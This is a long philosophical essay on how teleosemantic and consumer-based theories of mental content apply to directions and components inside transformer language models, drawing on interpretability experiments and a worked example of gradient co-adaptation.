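Millikan objects to theories based on information on the grounds that information can't help a system that can't interpret it. In a passage quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, she imagines a state full of natural signs and argues that they could not serve the system as information "unless the signs were understood by the system". She means that something about the consumer must make it take a sign to indicate one thing and not another.

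The complaint is most serious for errors. Baker and colleagues concede that Level 1 provides no way to identify a misrepresentation. Their example is a person who wears prism glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. It's natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents the object's location, but its states carry exactly as much information about that location as they would without the glasses.

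They reply that a task or a format can supply the missing standard for error. Suppose a brain area responds to electrical outlets just as it responds to faces. Judged by information alone, its activity represents "a face or something that looks like one" and is never wrong. But if the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. Alternatively, suppose the activity differs slightly between faces and outlets, and a linear decoder separates most of them but misclassifies a few. Those few can then count as misrepresentations.

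The appeal to format reintroduces the consumer, because it makes the state wrong only relative to a decoder. If the system contains that decoder, the decoder reads the state and is plausibly its consumer. If researchers have only imagined the decoder, a different one would yield different mistakes, and nothing in the system would determine which mistakes count.

The appeal to a task is more promising, but something has to determine the task. For example, a direction might be active before the word "bug", whether the text is about insects or software. Its activity in software text is an error if its task is to detect insects, but not if its task is to predict the word. A researcher who chooses between these tasks is therefore also choosing what counts as an error. To avoid this, a theory that doesn't appeal to consumers needs some other fact about the system that determines the task.

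### Theories based on the producer

The producer's function is one possible source of that fact. Biologists already distinguish between normal functioning and malfunction, as a review of Karen Neander's work points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A mechanism whose function is to produce a state in response to a certain feature can fail to do so, and this seems to be a failure even without a consumer.

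Philosophers often associate this approach with Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but use is still important in his theory. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) retells one of Dretske's cases, in which an animal learns that a light means there is a peanut on its right. Reaching to the right brings a reward, which strengthens the tendency to reach when the light comes on. The animal's inner state comes to represent that there is a peanut on the right because that information explains why the tendency persisted. Shea groups Dretske with Millikan because both tie content to whatever explains successful behaviour.

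Neander's theory is more thoroughly based on the producer. She holds that content concerns the features a system has the function of responding to, and that the system must be able to tell these features apart from others. If a frog snaps at a dark speck that isn't a fly, nothing in its visual system has malfunctioned, so on her account the visual state was correct and meant something like "small, dark, moving thing". The same approach would favour Pietroski's view that the kimu's inner state means red, even though it helps keep them away from predators.

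Shea objects that this makes content poor at explaining failure. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that aren't food, and goes hungry. If its states mean only "small, dark, moving thing", they are all accurate, so they don't help explain why it goes hungry. He also points out that Neander needs a special principle to make the content about objects in the world rather than the light that reaches the eye.

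For a transformer, a producer-based theory would focus on the upstream components that write a direction and the features of the text that make them write it. Researchers would not have to choose among the hundreds of components that may read a refusal vector. But errors would be hard to identify, because a trained model's weights stay fixed and each component computes the same function on every text. Suppose a component writes a signal of harm whenever the word "kill" appears, even in a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. If an error requires the producer to malfunction, this is not an error, and the signal may mean only that the word is present. To say that it means "harmful request", a producer theorist would need to show that training gave the component the function of detecting harm, and the most obvious evidence for this is how the rest of the network uses the signal.

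### Yetman's four conditions

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman requires use without assigning it to a component. A system's internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanisms behind this behaviour.

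Information is measured as mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H(R) is the average surprise at learning the value of R and H(R | z) is the average surprise that remains once z is known. If a direction is active on half of all texts, H(R) is one bit. If those are exactly the French texts, knowing whether a text is French removes all the surprise, so the direction carries one bit of information about whether a text is French.

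Yetman illustrates the other conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates with the map exploits its information, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had, but it doesn't represent them, because its owner does nothing related to ink.

These conditions are weaker than Millikan's in several respects. The whole system exploits the information, so no part of it needs the function of responding to R. None of the conditions concerns the system's history, either. Researchers would still have to intervene on R to check its causal role and rule out an idle variable such as D₁, but they could stop once they knew R contributes to the behaviour in the right way. Yetman claims only that the four conditions together are enough for representation, and takes no position on whether each is necessary.

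Unlike Shea, Yetman also doesn't tie representation to success. A person who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and Yetman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that they have no map. The example is convincing, but dropping the link to success makes errors harder to define. Suppose a model reliably calls statements false when a certain direction is active and true when it isn't, and nearly all its verdicts are wrong. The direction could mean "true", with the later network using it backwards, or it could mean "false" and be active for the wrong statements. Mutual information and the robustness of the behaviour are the same either way. The conventions of map-making determine whether a printed map is wrong or being misread, but a direction in a residual stream has no such conventions.

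### How far Shea requires a consumer

Shea's views on consumers have changed. In 2007 he accepted Millikan's framework but argued that a state must also have carried information, during selection, about the condition it represents. He restates this requirement in his 2018 book. One reason for adding it was that if a representation is true simply when it occurs and the consumer's behaviour will succeed, then saying that the behaviour succeeded because the representation was true explains little.

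By 2018, Shea had dropped the consumer from his general theory. He grants that appealing to a consumer works well for signals between animals, such as beaver tail slaps. Within a brain, however, behaviour usually depends on several interacting representations, and there may be no subsystem that takes them all as input and produces behaviour. Treating each stage of processing as the consumer of the stage before it raises another problem, because the consumer's outputs would be further representations, and it's unclear how to define success for them without circularity.

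His replacement begins with what he calls task functions. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system can produce it in varied circumstances, and if evolution, learning from feedback, deliberate design or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised the tendency to produce it. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm.

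In Shea's toy example, a robot moves along a line to reach a charger. One component, r, tracks the robot's position and another, t, stores the charger's. A third computes δ = t − r, which sets the robot's speed. If r is 3 and t is 10, δ is 7 and the robot moves forward until δ reaches 0. If the line is lit from one side, r also correlates with brightness. But r represents position, because its correlation with position explains the robot's success directly, while brightness explains it only because it varies with position. Recharging has stabilised the robot's behaviour, which gives a standard for error without a separate consumer. If r is 5 when the robot is really at 3, the false value explains why the robot stops short of the charger.

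On Shea's theory, the signal that GPT-2 small writes at the last position in the name task represents the order of the names because its correlation with that order helps explain how the model finds the right name across many sentences. This assumes that training is a stabilising process, which seems to follow from Shea's counting learning as one. Researchers need to know about the name movers to work out the algorithm, but the name movers don't determine the content by themselves. If another model carried out the same step through fifty interacting components, with no clear consumer, its signal could have the same content.

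In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) refer to Shea's "emphasis on the downstream consumers of representations" and conclude that researchers need to analyse the mechanisms of language models to find out what the models represent. The reference to consumers misdescribes the theory in Shea's 2018 book. He counts it as an advantage of his account that consumers don't have to help determine content, and later in the book he speaks of giving up the requirement that they do. But Landau and Keren are right that what happens downstream matters to him, and their practical conclusion still holds, because researchers can't identify an algorithm without studying the mechanism that carries it out.

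### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea's second basis for content shows especially clearly that he still requires representations to be used, even though he doesn't require a particular consumer. This basis is a correspondence between relations among a system's internal states and relations among things in the world. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and the rat can use these links to plan a route. For such a correspondence to provide content, later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system's tasks.

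Many correspondences fail this test. The vervet monkeys' calls for eagles, leopards and snakes could be ordered to match how high off the ground each predator usually is. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so the calls don't represent height. Shea even says the same of honeybee dances. The relations between dances mirror the relations between directions, but a bee follows only one dance at a time.

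*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this kind of theory to language models. In one of its examples, researchers trained probes that could recover the dates of historical events from a model's activations, and the dates lay in order along a direction. In another, models' activations for colour words had a modest but statistically significant resemblance to the arrangement of the colours themselves.

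Williams argues that such findings don't yet show that the models represent time or colour. The match could be a coincidence, or the activations could mirror some other structure that resembles the one in the world, such as patterns in how people write about colours. He holds that a match counts as a representation only if it helps explain the model's success at some task. Suitable tasks may be hard to identify, because a model that only receives and produces text may seem to have no tasks that involve the world beyond it. Still, he takes seriously the possibility that such models represent that world.

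An attention head's QK circuit is one part of a transformer that could exploit a correspondence, because it compares vectors from two token positions. Suppose a model answers questions about which of two events came first. If a head compares where the events lie along the date direction, moving one event past the other should reverse the answer, and moving them closer together should cause more mistakes. If the model instead looks up each pair of events separately, their order along that direction would not affect the answer.

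### Causal abstraction as a middle way

Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It goes further than asking whether a state has an effect, but it doesn't require a consumer. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable depends on others. The network implements the algorithm if there is a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's, along with a matching translation ω from changes to the network to changes to the algorithm, such that

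τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

The example algorithm has the same inputs and outputs as the earlier circuit but uses different steps. It computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair of inputs matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second pair does. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A small neural network implements this algorithm. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two inputs. Both units are 0 when these inputs match, and otherwise exactly one is 1, so B₁ corresponds to the two units together but not to either alone.

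Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so the output is 0. If we replace the values of the two hidden units with those from an input whose first pair matches, the output should change to 1 under the algorithm, and the network's output does change to 1. Such tests are evidence that the two units represent whether the first pair matches, and don't merely affect the output.

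Three of the four units in the network's next layer read this pair of hidden units, but none of the three corresponds to anything in the algorithm. The account therefore assigns the pair a role in the computation without including its immediate readers. This makes it look like a middle way, because the state must have the right causes and effects, which is more than a probe can show, but there is no need to identify which component has the function of responding to it.

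The difficulty is deciding which translations to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the earlier circuit, in which nothing reads D₁, can be redescribed as this algorithm. The redescription keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. This variable indicates whether the second pair matches, and the output depends on it and D₁ just as it does on B₁ and B₂. Changing D₁ while keeping the new variable fixed requires flipping D₂ as well, so the output now changes on all 16 inputs, whereas changing D₁ had no effect under the original description.

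The dispute over Makelov and colleagues' tiny network was about a similar redescription. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that loose limits on translation may allow too many claims about representation. A natural limit would be to accept only variables that the network's own components write and read separately. This would rule out the redescription of D₁, but the components that read a state would then help determine whether it represents anything.

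## What a state means when several components read it

If the components that read a state help determine what it represents, a state read by several components might represent several things. The components that read a direction in the residual stream may use it in very different ways, whereas beavers that hear a tail slap all respond by diving.

### Directions that many components read

Many components could read almost any direction, but in trained models they seem to respond more strongly to some directions than to others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports evidence of this for the token vectors of the Jacobian lens, each of which tends to make the model output a particular token, immediately or later. The Anthropic researchers compared how strongly the MLP layers and attention heads of Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to these vectors and to other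 directions.

For MLP layers, they took a vector v of length one from one layer, fed it into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of the output:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(r)‖

where r stands for random directions of the same length. The gain of token vectors is close to 1 in the early layers, rises to about 10 in the middle layers and falls again near the end. The directions that single neurons in the preceding layer write have a gain of about 1 throughout. The measure is only approximate, because an MLP normally receives v together with everything else in the stream, and the rest can push neurons above or below their thresholds.

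A large output can also come from a few neurons or from many, so the researchers compared each neuron's weights with a pool that contained equal numbers of token vectors and neuron directions from adjacent layers. The closest match was a token vector for about 15 per cent of neurons before the middle layers and for 60 to 65 per cent in the middle layers. Most middle-layer neurons are therefore aligned with the token vectors as a group, although each neuron could be aligned with a different token vector.

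Attention heads can carry a vector to later positions. The Anthropic researchers scored each head on how much its OV circuit amplifies token vectors and how faithfully it copies them. A faithful copy of the vector for "France" is more similar to that vector than to any other token's vector. They called the top 1 per cent of middle-layer heads on these two measures broadcast heads. When they looked for heads that amplify and copy rotated versions of the token vectors, or directions that neurons write, they found no comparably distinct group.

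They then set the output of the broadcast heads to zero at every position and, as a control, did the same to random heads from the same layers. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25 after they removed the broadcast heads, compared with 86 per cent for the control heads. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the control heads. The effect on the model's reports was much larger. In the implanted-thought test, removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the control heads did not reduce it.

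The broadcast heads read the token vectors, but they mostly relay them. Copying the vector for "France" to a later position is useful only if some component there makes good use of the copy. A relay therefore lets more components read a state without adding a new condition that the state has to match.

### One vector as input to several operations

A more direct test is to change one vector and see whether several different operations respond correctly. The Anthropic researchers wrote prompts that ask for different facts about the same thing, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They then swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector at every token position in a band of middle layers, in the same way for each prompt. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

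The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations and four items in each category. Each operation had 12 swaps per category, for a total of 192 trials. The answer that matched the new item became the model's first choice in 76 trials, and in 101 at double the swap strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials at normal strength, while month swaps worked partially, animal swaps rarely, and number-word swaps never.

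Most failures occurred where the original item's vector was only weakly present before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers in another part of the stream, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The result for countries is strong evidence that a single vector can be the input to several operations, but the finding may not hold for every kind of concept.

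The experiment measures total effects, because all later components could respond to the swap, and it doesn't identify which components retrieve a capital or a language. Different heads and MLP layers could retrieve each kind of fact, or the same ones could retrieve all of them, with the rest of the prompt determining which fact they retrieve. In the second case, the vector would have one consumer with several responses.

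### Four accounts of content

Suppose, however, that the operations do belong to separate consumers. There are at least four views of what the vector then represents:

- It has a separate content for each consumer.
- It has one content, which is the condition that all its consumers need in order to succeed.
- It has one content, which comes from the consumer whose use of the vector best explains why training kept it.
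- Its content is really indeterminate, because several conditions qualify and nothing singles out one of them.

Three components might read a vector for France to return the country's capital, language and currency. The first raises the score of "Paris", the second "French" and the third "euro", and each succeeds only if the country in question is France. The first also depends on Paris being the capital of France, but that fact stays the same from one text to the next and is built into the component's weights, so it is a background condition, like oxygen for the diving beavers.

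All four accounts can therefore assign the vector the same content, that the country in question is France. This content is the same for each of the three consumers, and it doesn't matter which of them did most to preserve the vector, so a state with several consumers doesn't necessarily have several contents.

The standard teleosemantic treatment of multiple responses supports this. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga imagines beavers that respond to a tail slap by hiding, running, going to attack the intruder, guarding the burrow, or stopping to think. If all these responses helped to preserve the signal, it still means that a predator is near, because each response was useful only when one was. Millikan makes a similar point about the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help someone stay dry or work out whether Susan returned the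 umbrella, and both uses require the umbrella to be there.

The accounts diverge when consumers need different conditions to hold. Suppose a text is about West Germany in 1970, and the model activates its ordinary vector for Germany. The component that returns the language correctly produces "German", but the component that returns the capital produces "Berlin", when the capital was Bonn. We can suppose the language component only needed the country to be a German state, while the capital component needed it to be present-day Germany.

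If each consumer determines the content for itself, the vector is correct for the language component and false for the capital component. If the content is only the condition that both components need, the vector means "a German state" and is correct. The capital component then fails because it also needs the text to be about the present, and the text is not. If the consumer that best explains the vector's survival determines the content, the vector is false if that consumer is the capital component and correct if it is the language component.

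Each of these accounts has a cost. Separate contents are informative, but we can't call the vector false without naming a consumer. An account based on a shared condition avoids this, but the condition may become very weak. If N₁, N₂ and so on are the sets of conditions that the consumers need, the content has to come from

N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ N₃ ∩ …

and this intersection can only stay the same or shrink as consumers are added. For the refusal vector, which has dozens or hundreds of direct readers, there might be nothing left. Researchers who adopt this account must also separate consumers from mere readers before they start, since one component that responds by accident could otherwise remove a condition that all the real consumers share. Artiga makes a related point about animals, arguing that a signal has a definite content only if a definite set of responses counts towards it.

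If the most important consumer determines what a state means, the state has a single and possibly specific content. But that content could change with the mixture of training texts, even if the finished components behave identically. A vector for Germany might mean one thing in a model trained mainly on travel guides and another in a model trained mainly on dictionaries. Millikan's theory allows this because it makes content depend on history. This dependence is harder to accept when two consumers contributed almost equally, since a few more documents of one kind could then change what the vector represents. The account also requires evidence about which consumer the training signal favoured.

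### Indeterminacy as a real property

The remaining option is to accept that the state has no single content. The philosopher Karl Bergman defends this view for simple representations, such as the frog's signal, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021). Small dark moving things, flies and food are all part of the explanation of how the signal helped frogs. Philosophers have argued for decades about which one is the content, and Bergman thinks the best explanation of their disagreement is that the signal doesn't have just one.

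Bergman compares this with two other kinds of indeterminacy. In Saul Kripke's sceptical problem, past uses of a word fit infinitely many rules, so nothing limits its future use and meaning becomes impossible. A vague word such as "bald" is unsettled only within limits, since it plainly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair, and people communicate with it successfully. Bergman argues that the frog's signal is more like the vague word. Its content could be "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" or "food", but not "air-gun pellet", even though a pellet would trigger it, because snapping at pellets never helped frogs survive.

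*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) develops the view but withdraws part of the comparison with vague words. It's unsettled whether a vague word has any particular precise content, whereas the frog's signal definitely meets the requirements for several contents. Bergman calls this set of contents the signal's indeterminacy profile, and he argues that the profile can fill the role philosophers give to content. "Food" makes better sense of why the frog snaps, while "small, dark, moving thing" better describes what the signal reliably indicates, so a theorist who chooses one describes only part of the facts.

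Error then comes in degrees, and a signal can be wrong in some respects but not others. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, the signal matches past successes in that something small and dark moved, but differs from them in that the speck wasn't food. To the objection that truth doesn't come in degrees, Bergman replies that correctness for such states need not be truth, which may apply only to propositions or language-like representations. The simplest version of his theory also allows implausible readings of the signal, such as "there is an image on the retina", and he leaves open whether to exclude them.

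Bergman's argument concerns different conditions in the explanation of one mechanism's success, not several consumers. His approach would give the vector for Germany at least two contents, "a German state" and "present-day Germany", and count it as correct in one respect and incorrect in the other. This is close to giving each consumer its own content, but Bergman assigns all the contents to the state itself, so even a state with a single consumer can have several.

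Extending Bergman's view to several consumers loses one of its advantages. In the frog's case, the candidate contents are compatible because they all come from a single explanation of how frogs caught food. Bergman relies on this when he argues that the whole profile describes the signal better than any one content. The signal could not indicate the whole profile if the profile included both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect". Conditions drawn from separate consumers need not be compatible.

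### Reports and instructions

Consumers can also differ in whether they treat a state as a report or an instruction. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, such as the honeybee's dance, are both. Their descriptive content is the condition that the consumer's success depends on, and their directive content is the effect it is their function to produce.

A language model's plan for a rhyme is a good candidate for such a state. The Anthropic researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked it to complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the "fight" vector with the "light" vector, the line ended in "morning light". The change affected the choice of "morning" as well as the final word.

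The model has to choose a word that goes well with the line's ending, and it has to produce that ending. The vector serves as a report that the line will end in "fight" for the first job and as an instruction to write "fight" for the second. The experiment doesn't show that different components do these jobs, but if they do, giving the vector a separate content for each consumer is a natural way to describe the division. An account based on a shared condition also works, because "coming" is a good choice only if "fight" follows, and writing "fight" is a good choice only if the line should end that way. On that account, the vector has one descriptive content and directs two effects.

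Letting the most important consumer decide what the vector means is less satisfactory here, because it would make the vector mainly a forecast or mainly a command, although each use depends on the other. Bergman doesn't discuss directive content, so his view would need an addition to cover this case. He could allow a profile to include instructions as well as descriptions, but an instruction isn't correct or incorrect in the way a description is.

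Another experiment suggests that a model can use the same concept in opposite ways at different depths. The Anthropic researchers wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's vector from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say the implied word in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say the implied word in the second, where it was supposed to avoid that word. Removing the vector of another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

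In the earlier layers, the vector seems to serve as a report of which country the sentence implies, and later components use this report to suppress the name. In the later layers, it works more like an instruction to say the name. But the lens has a separate set of vectors for each layer, and two vectors labeled "France" may point in different directions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that one state has two contents, because it could involve two states with one use each.

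Artiga would also question the description of one reader as using a report and another as following an instruction. According to Artiga, anyone who accepts both the standard theory and Millikan's account of directive content must conclude that every representation has both kinds. The argument has three steps:

- Every representation has a consumer, and some condition in the world explains how that consumer succeeds. The representation therefore describes that condition.
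- Every representation is supposed to make its consumer do something. If that is enough for directive content, the representation also directs that effect.
- Both features follow from what the theory says a representation is, so no representation could lack either kind of content.

This is awkward for Millikan, who holds that some human beliefs are purely descriptive and some other mental states purely directive. A main attraction of pushmi-pullyu representations was that they might explain how purely directive states, such as desires, developed from simpler ones, which they can't do if nothing can be purely directive.

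Papineau suggests that an internal state becomes purely informational, with no directive content, once it is no longer tied to specific behaviour. Artiga answers that such a flexible state still needs a set of responses to fix its descriptive content. We can say that all the imagined beavers' responses required a predator only by considering what the beavers do. That set of responses, even if large, is then what the state is supposed to produce.

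Artiga's argument applies to an experiment in which a model was shown a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, was told that the latest outcome had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after "happy" and "switch" after "sad", and the Anthropic researchers reversed the model's choice by swapping the two. The "switch" state seems to be a command, but on Artiga's argument it also describes the last choice as having turned out badly, because switching is useful only in that case.

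If Artiga is right, the vector for France also directs the components that read it to produce "Paris", "French" and "euro". Every direction with a consumer is then partly an instruction, so calling one an instruction is less informative. For language models, it may be more useful to ask whether the model's own response brings about the condition that the state describes. By this test, the state for "fight" is a plan because the model makes the line end in that word, while the state for France is a report because the model's response doesn't determine what the question is about. The test can separate the two even if both have directive content.

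### A direction that separates true from false statements

Consumers of a truth direction might need conditions that differ in more important ways. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found such directions in Llama 2 models. They prompted the model to label simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", as true or false. To locate the relevant states, they copied parts of the residual stream between runs on true and false versions of a statement. Some of the states that affected the answer were at the end of the statement, in the middle layers.

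They then changed the states there along the direction that separated true statements from false ones. Pushing a false statement's state towards the true side made the model more likely to label the statement true, and pushing a true statement's state the other way had the opposite effect. A direction found by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones had a larger effect than one taken from a standard trained classifier, although both separated the statements well.

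These results show only total effects. Marks and Tegmark changed a state at the end of the statement and measured the answer at a later token, after every component in between had responded. At least one attention head must have carried the effect to that token, but the experiment doesn't show which heads did, or whether an MLP layer at the end of the statement read the direction first.

The 2026 study by Ahmad and colleagues comes closer to tracing the readers, because it measured how individual later components respond when the signal behind a true-or-false verdict changes. Most of those that clearly responded opposed the signal, but this can happen without "true" being read as "false". A component whose function is to prevent an exaggerated verdict succeeds only if the signal really favours that verdict, and so does a component whose function is to strengthen it. The signal can therefore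 have the same content for both, just as some of Artiga's beavers flee from a predator while others attack it.

This study's signal came from the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict, so it may be closer in meaning to "answer 'true'" than to "this statement is true". Neither study identifies a component that reads a truth direction for any purpose other than giving a verdict, so we don't know whether one exists.

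Two components could use the same direction for different information. During pretraining, a model processes many texts in which nobody asks whether a statement is true. A component that helps predict how such a text continues may need information about whether the writer accepts the statement, because writers tend to build on what they accept. A component that answers factual questions needs information about whether the statement is true. Acceptance and truth usually coincide. If a direction was active at 1,000 statements that their writers accepted, and 950 of those were true, it would have given the first component the right information every time and the second 95 per cent of the time.

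Suppose a misinformed travel writer states that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the direction is active. The table shows what each account implies if both components are consumers.

| What fixes the content | Content of the state | Assessment in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Each consumer separately | "The writer accepts this" for the component that predicts the text, "this is true" for the one that answers questions | Correct for the first component, false for the second |
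| The condition that all consumers need | None, unless both components need some weaker condition | No assessment, or one based on the weaker condition |
| The consumer that best explains why training kept the state | Either "the writer accepts this" or "this is true" | Correct in the first case, false in the second |
| Nothing selects one content (Bergman) | Both | Correct in one respect, incorrect in another |

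The shared condition worked well for countries but does badly here. Neither component strictly needs "people generally accept this statement", a possible shared condition that would often hold when either succeeded. The travel text follows the writer's beliefs, whatever other people think, and a widely accepted statement can be false.

Giving each consumer its own content handles the case best, because it predicts that the model will continue the travel text well but answer a factual question about Australia badly. If we said only that the state is false, or only that it is correct, we would leave one of these results unexplained. Bergman's account can make the same predictions, but only if we also record which content matters to which component. When all the consumers need the same condition, as they seem to for France, a single content explains just as much.

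### Correct for one reader and false for another

The same state can therefore be correct for one consumer and false for another if the two needed different conditions during training. Finding two outputs that disagree is not enough to show that this happens in a real model, because the outputs may depend on different states.

One experiment shows how this can happen. The Anthropic researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" vector with the "French" vector at the tokens of the question that followed. Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

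The components that continued the text apparently didn't use the swapped vector at all, even though the lens showed "Spanish" about as often in that task as in the others. They must have relied on other information about the language, which could have come from the passage itself, because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that the vector was false for the components that named the language and correct for those that continued the text.

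A similar experiment on line lengths swapped counts at every position. When the model had to continue a passage with lines of a certain width, the lens showed no numbers, and changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't affect where the line broke. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model thus represented the same length in at least two ways, each read by different components.

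To find a real conflict, researchers would need to show that two components read the same direction at the same position. They could use edge patching to change what one component receives without changing the other's input. They would also need texts in which only one of the suspected conditions holds, such as false statements by sincere writers and true statements by characters who don't believe them. If changing the direction for one component affected only the continuation of the text, and changing it for the other affected only factual answers, the two would be plausible consumers with different requirements.

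A direct contradiction is less likely than this kind of partial mismatch. Suppose one component succeeded only when a statement was true, and another only when it was false. For both to benefit, the state would have to occur often with both true and false statements. It would then be a poor guide to truth by itself, and the components would need a second signal to distinguish the two cases. We could more naturally say that the state and the second signal together represent whether the statement is true.

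Millikan's theory also requires that both components be consumers, which means the components that write the direction must have adapted to serve both of them. Suppose training shaped the direction only because it helped predict how texts continue, and the component that answers factual questions came to exploit it later. That component would be like the hawk that finds scrubwrens by their calls. Its answer about Australia would be wrong even though the state it relied on was not false.

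## Whether backpropagation adapts producers and consumers to each other

Whether the component that answers factual questions is like the hawk depends on how training affected the direction it reads. Under the co-adaptation condition, Artiga's second clause, the producer's and consumer's proper working must each be a Normal condition for the other's function. Scrubwrens meet this condition because callers and listeners evolved together over many generations. A transformer's components don't reproduce, and training instead uses backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly to lower the loss.

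### Two weights

Take a producer and a consumer with one weight each. The producer multiplies an input x by a, giving the state ax, and the consumer multiplies this state by w. The output is therefore y = wax. If the target is t and the loss is L = ½(y − t)², the gradients are

∂L/∂a = (y − t)·w·x

∂L/∂w = (y − t)·a·x

Each gradient contains the other component's weight. With x = t = 1, a producer weight a = 0.5 and a consumer weight w = 0.1, the output is 0.05 and the error y − t is −0.95. The gradients are −0.095 for a and −0.475 for w. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises a by 0.0095 and w by 0.0475. The consumer's weight changes five times as fast because the state it receives is fairly strong, while the consumer's small weight shrinks the correction that reaches the producer.

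If we freeze w at 0, a never changes, however large the error, because the producer has no effect on the output. If w starts at 0 but is trained, it rises to 0.05 in the first step and a starts to change in the second. If w and a both start at 0, neither ever changes.

Training also gives the two weights the same sign. From the starting point above, both end up positive. If a starts at −0.5 instead, w soon turns negative as well, and the negative state leads to the same correct output. Both networks work, but connecting the producer from one to the consumer from the other would give an output of −1.

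In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The squares of the weights then change at these rates:

d(a²)/dt = 2a·(da/dt) = −2(y − t)·w·a·x

d(w²)/dt = 2w·(dw/dt) = −2(y − t)·w·a·x

The right-hand sides are identical, so a² − w² stays constant at its initial value, 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. Training ends when wa = 1, which gives a ≈ 1.06 and w ≈ 0.94, so the weights start in a ratio of five to one and end almost equal. With steps of 0.1, a² − w² is only approximately constant, and it falls to 0.238 after the first step.

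A similar law holds when a linear producer with matrix A writes a vector that a linear consumer with matrix B reads. Under gradient flow, AAᵀ − BᵀB stays constant. AAᵀ describes how strongly the producer writes along each direction, and BᵀB describes how strongly the consumer reads along it. If both matrices start small, the difference stays close to zero, so the directions that the producer writes most strongly become the ones that the consumer reads most strongly. This is only a rough guide to transformers, because their components are nonlinear and connect to many others, and because researchers usually train them with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps.

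Joint learning is slow at first when the weights are small. Under gradient flow, the error shrinks at a rate of (a² + w²)x². With x = 1, that rate is 0.0002 when both weights are 0.01 and 2 when both are 1, so the loss barely changes for a long time and then drops. If we freeze w at 1 and train only a, the rate is 1 throughout and the error shrinks exponentially from the start.

Now suppose a second consumer, with weight v, reads the same state and has its own target. The producer's gradient becomes

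∂L/∂a = (y₁ − t₁)·w·x + (y₂ − t₂)·v·x

The producer receives only the sum of the two signals, just as a component in a transformer receives one gradient summed over every route to the loss. The signals may conflict. If v is 0.2 and the second target is −1, the first consumer would raise a by 0.0095 and the second would lower it by 0.022, so a falls by 0.0125. This conflict ends after four steps, when v becomes negative and both consumers raise a.

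A conflict between consumers can last only if they need different information from a state that can't carry all of it. Suppose the producer computes a single number from two inputs of equal variance, x₁ and x₂, and one consumer has to reproduce x₁ while the other has to reproduce x₂. If the inputs are independent and errors on x₁ count more, the best solution stores only x₁ in the state, and the weight of the consumer reproducing x₂ falls to zero. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and both errors count equally, the best state is proportional to x₁ + x₂, which has a correlation of about 0.97 with each input but matches neither exactly.

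A truth direction could be this kind of compromise between what the writer accepts and what is true. But training could also give each consumer its own direction if that lowered the loss enough, since the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Experiments on components that learn together

Early evidence of co-adaptation in a large network came from an image classifier. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Jason Yosinski and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer network, froze the layers up to a chosen point, gave the layers above it new random weights, and retrained those on the same images. The network recovered its accuracy when that point was near the bottom or the top. When it was in the middle, the network did worse than the original unless they also retrained the lower layers.

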